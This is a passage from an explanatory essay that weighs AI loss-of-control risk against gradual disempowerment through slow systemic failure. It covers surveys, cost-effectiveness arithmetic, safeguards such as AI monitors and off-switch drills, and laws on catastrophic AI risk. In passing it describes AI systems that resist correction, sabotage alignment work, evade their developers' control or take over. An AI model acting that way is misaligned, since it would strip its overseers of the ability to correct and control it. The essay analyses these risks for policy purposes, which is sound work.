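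Newer surveys reach more people but combine the two risks in their questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. When the question was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent for nearly the same question, answered by an audience at Harvard. It attributes the difference to a combination of who chose to attend, changes in the question, and two years of progress in AI.

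Figures from famous people can also mix loss of control with other failures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list that puts Geoffrey Hinton at 50 per cent and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, above 95. It also quotes a figure of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but he was estimating the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through failures by people, companies and states as well as by AI models. The list puts Christiano at 50 per cent. In a 2023 post, he had given 22 per cent for an AI takeover and 46 per cent for humanity somehow ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

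These numbers are weak evidence because nobody can check them against past cases, and because people who think a risk is large are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Forecasts about society may be especially poor, which matters for slow failure because its damage is mostly social. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded.

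Leaving aside numerical estimates, the best argument for prioritising loss of control is that tests have already found AI models with unintended aims, and the models' abilities are growing quickly. Slow damage, however, can happen without unintended aims, and programs that worked as intended have already harmed hundreds of thousands of people, which is the best argument for prioritising it. But many steps separate a scandal like Robodebt from the end of civilisation, and much of the reasoning about those steps is speculative.

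### Severity and permanence

Loss of control is arguably the more severe risk, because an AI that worked against people might kill everyone. A 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths equals 80 million expected deaths. A slow failure that killed 100 million people would need to be 80 per cent likely to match that, even without counting the future generations who would never be born if everyone died.

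*Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that slow failure is milder than loss of control, because a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the two risks can't be ranked by severity. But it is much easier to believe that a slow failure would stop at famine or a long depression than that it would end in extinction.

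People also disagree about whether some of these outcomes are bad. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept a comfortable life without influence, but a person who values self-government would call it a catastrophe.

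One argument for prioritizing loss of control is that it may be irreversible. People may get only one attempt to prevent it, because an AI that resists correction will still resist it after the first mistake. Slow damage is usually reversible at first but becomes harder to reverse as experienced staff leave, which is a reason to start addressing it early, while a small effort can still achieve a lot.

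### The case for waiting

Davidson, by contrast, suggests that the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to leave most work on it until later. He argues that an AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, and that powerful opponents will resist efforts to stop it. In his view, gradual disempowerment has no such opponents. People will understand it better once it begins and will have better AI to help them, and if everyone is losing power, everyone will want to fix the problem.

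He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, and he thinks they would probably either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. This is a reasonable argument about disempowerment by AI that serves people imperfectly, but it doesn't address slow systemic failure, which can happen even when AI does what people tell it to.

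Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent harms for now, and develop protections against existential risk as AI approaches human ability. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation.

Waiting works only if the first clear sign comes early enough for people to agree on a remedy and carry it out before serious harm occurs. The Australian government kept Robodebt going for almost three years despite heavy public criticism, although stopping it needed only an order. Suppose agreement also takes three years in the claims office. If 80 experienced caseworkers are left, rebuilding the staff takes three more years, so the office needs six years' warning. If only 10 are left, rebuilding takes nine years, so it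 needs twelve years' warning.

Davidson claims that people will understand the problem better as it develops, but that also depends on someone noticing the problem. With Horizon, about ten years passed before a magazine connected the sub-postmasters' cases.

People who wait for AI to help may not get that help. In Davidson's own strongest case for gradual disempowerment, people who prefer flattering AI ignore rigorous studies showing that it gives worse advice. Those who waited would then be relying on assistants that told them not to worry. Duvenaud wants people to improve institutions before they lose their power in practice, because they will need that power to make the improvements.

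Still, Davidson is right that some things can wait. Nobody knows enough to design a tax system for an economy without wages, and a law written now could easily regulate the wrong thing, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Other measures are cheap and lose their value if they come late. After its caseworkers leave, an office can't record how they performed before the AI arrived, and it can't keep a few branches on the old system after closing them.

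### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to have more time than either side in this debate assumes. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and companies and laws have to change around it. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits at later stages. They expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

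Narayanan and Kapoor rank loss of control below social and economic harms. They think that controlling AI without first aligning it doesn't look especially hard. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, the erosion of trust and similar harms matter far more than catastrophic ones. To deal with catastrophic risks, they want governments to prioritise resilience. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, which fails once someone finds a cheap way to train an equivalent. Better defences make hospitals and power grids safer wherever an attack comes from.

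AI adoption in 2026 fits the economic part of the argument fairly well. The share of American employers using AI grew quickly, but few reported any change in staff numbers. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that access to a tool is little evidence of how people use it. In 2025 they pointed out that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users had been using its more advanced "thinking" models on any given day, and that ChatGPT had apparently taken a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. The second point now looks weak, since OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The slogan still holds, because a billion people could ask ChatGPT for recipes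 without any buyer or caseworker losing their job.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving the whole category low priority. On the first point, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability, professional codes and regulation stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. That may well be true of doctors, but a budget cut can remove a safeguard that everyone agrees is wise. The security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, for example, called human checking untenable and blamed a lack of resources.

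Slow adoption is also poor protection against slow failure. The city that went hungry after the flood had lost its buyers over fifteen years. A slow change gives people time to keep fallbacks working, but they have to use that time. The 2026 essay acknowledges that American governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it. The essay also acknowledges that slow adoption doesn't restrain attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company.

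Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. Evidence of such self-improvement was mixed by the end of the year. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November, the laboratory's chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

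### Where extra effort does more

Loss of control is easier to work on in one respect, because only a few companies build the most capable models. They can run tests and hold back a model that fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Slow damage comes from thousands of organisations, each buying AI systems that are useful to it. Part of addressing it, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, is making sure everyone can still meet their basic needs, which no AI company can do alone. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

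Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment, thinks work on both risks gets far too little money. He thinks working out how to keep civilisation as a whole serving people is more neglected, but also much harder to make progress on.

Suppose, using invented figures, that loss of control has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, slow damage has a 1 per cent chance, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. A grant that cuts the risk from loss of control by 2 per cent lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, from 10 to 9.8 per cent. The same grant spent on slow damage would do more good only if it cut that risk by more than 20 per cent, ten times the proportional reduction.

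Even if slow damage is the smaller risk, one more person may do more good working on it if few others do. Suppose loss of control is ten times as large a risk, and 1,000 people work on it while 50 work on slow damage. One more person adds 0.1 per cent to the first group and 2 per cent to the second, an increase 20 times as large. If the same proportional increase in effort reduced either risk by the same proportion, the newcomer would do twice as much good on slow damage. That advantage disappears if slow damage is at least twice as hard to reduce.

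The answer changes more if slow damage makes loss of control more likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that organisations let their fallbacks decay. The chance of a catastrophe from loss of control is 16 per cent if they do and 4 per cent if they don't, which still averages 10 per cent. The 1 per cent risk from slow damage arises only if the fallbacks decay. Now suppose some effort cuts the chance of decay by a tenth, from 50 to 45 per cent:

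- the risk from loss of control falls from 10 to 9.4 per cent (0.45 × 16 + 0.55 × 4);
- the risk from slow damage falls from 1 to 0.9 per cent.

The total reduction is 0.7 points instead of 0.1. Work on slow damage now reduces total risk more than work on loss of control if its proportional reduction is more than about 1.4 times as large (10 ÷ 7), rather than ten times. If the link is weaker, for example if the chance of losing control is 11 per cent with decay and 9 per cent without, the threshold is five times.

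Nobody has measured this link. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of power, such as a coup, made easier by people's weakened ties to the state. But the calculation works only if decay causes some of the extra risk. Carelessness might instead lead societies both to dismiss their caseworkers and to skip safety tests. Paying to keep the caseworkers would then improve testing less than calculated.

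Work on loss of control could also raise the risk of slow failure if managers replace more staff as they come to trust AI more. If, in the original example, every 1 per cent cut in the risk of loss of control raised the risk of slow failure by 2 per cent, the threshold would fall from ten times to eight.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

These calculations assume that effort spent on one risk is not available for the other. Many critics think the two risks also compete for public attention. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

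Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each participant saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

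The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

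This is good evidence that five headlines don't make people forget about bias or unemployment. It is weaker evidence about how parliaments use their limited debating time or what newspapers choose to cover. The experiments also didn't cover slow systemic failure, which most participants had probably never heard of.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on several of the supposed causes of distraction. For instance, technology executives dominate debates about AI policy and ask to regulate themselves, but companies in other industries do the same without talking about extinction. California's legislature dealt with both kinds of harm in 2025, when it passed laws on companion chatbots and catastrophic risk in the same session.

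Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern about AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Slow failure might also be hard to campaign on, because its early stages look like benefits, such as lower prices and shorter queues.

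### Safeguards that help with both, and some that conflict

An organisation can sometimes guard against both risks at once. The finance column *AI and Systemic Risk* (Naked Capitalism, 2025) lists hard-to-detect errors, excessive trust and hard-to-monitor systems among the dangers of AI tools. Each would leave a bank exposed whether its AI was obedient or misaligned. Trained staff also help in both cases, as the hospital example showed.

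A drill that turns the AI off for a day tests the off switch and the fallback together. Introducing a model in a few offices first limits what it can reach if it is misaligned, and leaves the other offices as a comparison. Reports of near misses could reveal a model that exceeds its authority or a review team that has stopped paying attention.

Other safeguards conflict with each other. A regulator can watch a few suppliers more closely than many, but having fewer suppliers increases the risk that many offices fail at once because they use the same model. Suppose a country has 20 inspectors. If it has two AI suppliers, each gets ten inspectors, who cut its chance of a serious failure from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. If it has 20 suppliers, each gets one inspector, and its chance of failure stays at 1 per cent. With two suppliers, half the country's offices fail at once about every hundred years.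 With 20, a twentieth of them fail about every five years. The average damage is twice as high with 20 suppliers, but the other offices could probably cover for a missing twentieth, and they could not cover for a missing half.

Models that anyone can download raise a similar conflict. A hospital can keep running its own copy if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, and a wider choice of models makes it easier to avoid depending on one. But nobody can recall those copies if the model turns out to be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose heavy restrictions, partly because downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so the restrictions would gain little time. Someone worried about loss of control might still think a few months worth having.

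Using AI to monitor AI also has mixed effects on the two risks. An AI monitor can check every action another system takes, which would be impractical for a human team. But if managers then dismiss the human reviewers, the organisation loses a fallback, and the monitor may miss the same problems as the system it checks. The organisation could keep the benefit and avoid most of the drawbacks by keeping some reviewers to check a random sample of actions from scratch.

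### What three laws cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering both risks. It classifies AI as high-risk if it decides who gets public benefits or acts as a safety component in electricity or water supply. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. However, an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

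The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models doesn't give shared-model failure the same status as loss of control, although the legal definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover some cases of it. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans as a way to make a high-risk system robust, but it doesn't require an office to keep enough staff to work without AI. A supermarket's purchasing tool would not normally count as high-risk.

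California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. They must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the biggest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition covers much of loss of control but excludes slow failure, both because the damage would come from many incidents and because the AI would be doing what its users asked.

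New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap, in that neither law places any requirements on a benefits office or a supermarket.

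A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic safety laws doesn't extend to laws on the harms of present AI, such as misinformation and lost jobs. A rule that essential services must keep a tested fallback would fit their approach well, since it builds resilience and leaves developers free to release what they like. The EU already has similar rules for finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to assess how far they depend on a few technology suppliers, test their continuity plans, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. But a bank could meet those requirements by moving to another AI supplier, without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.
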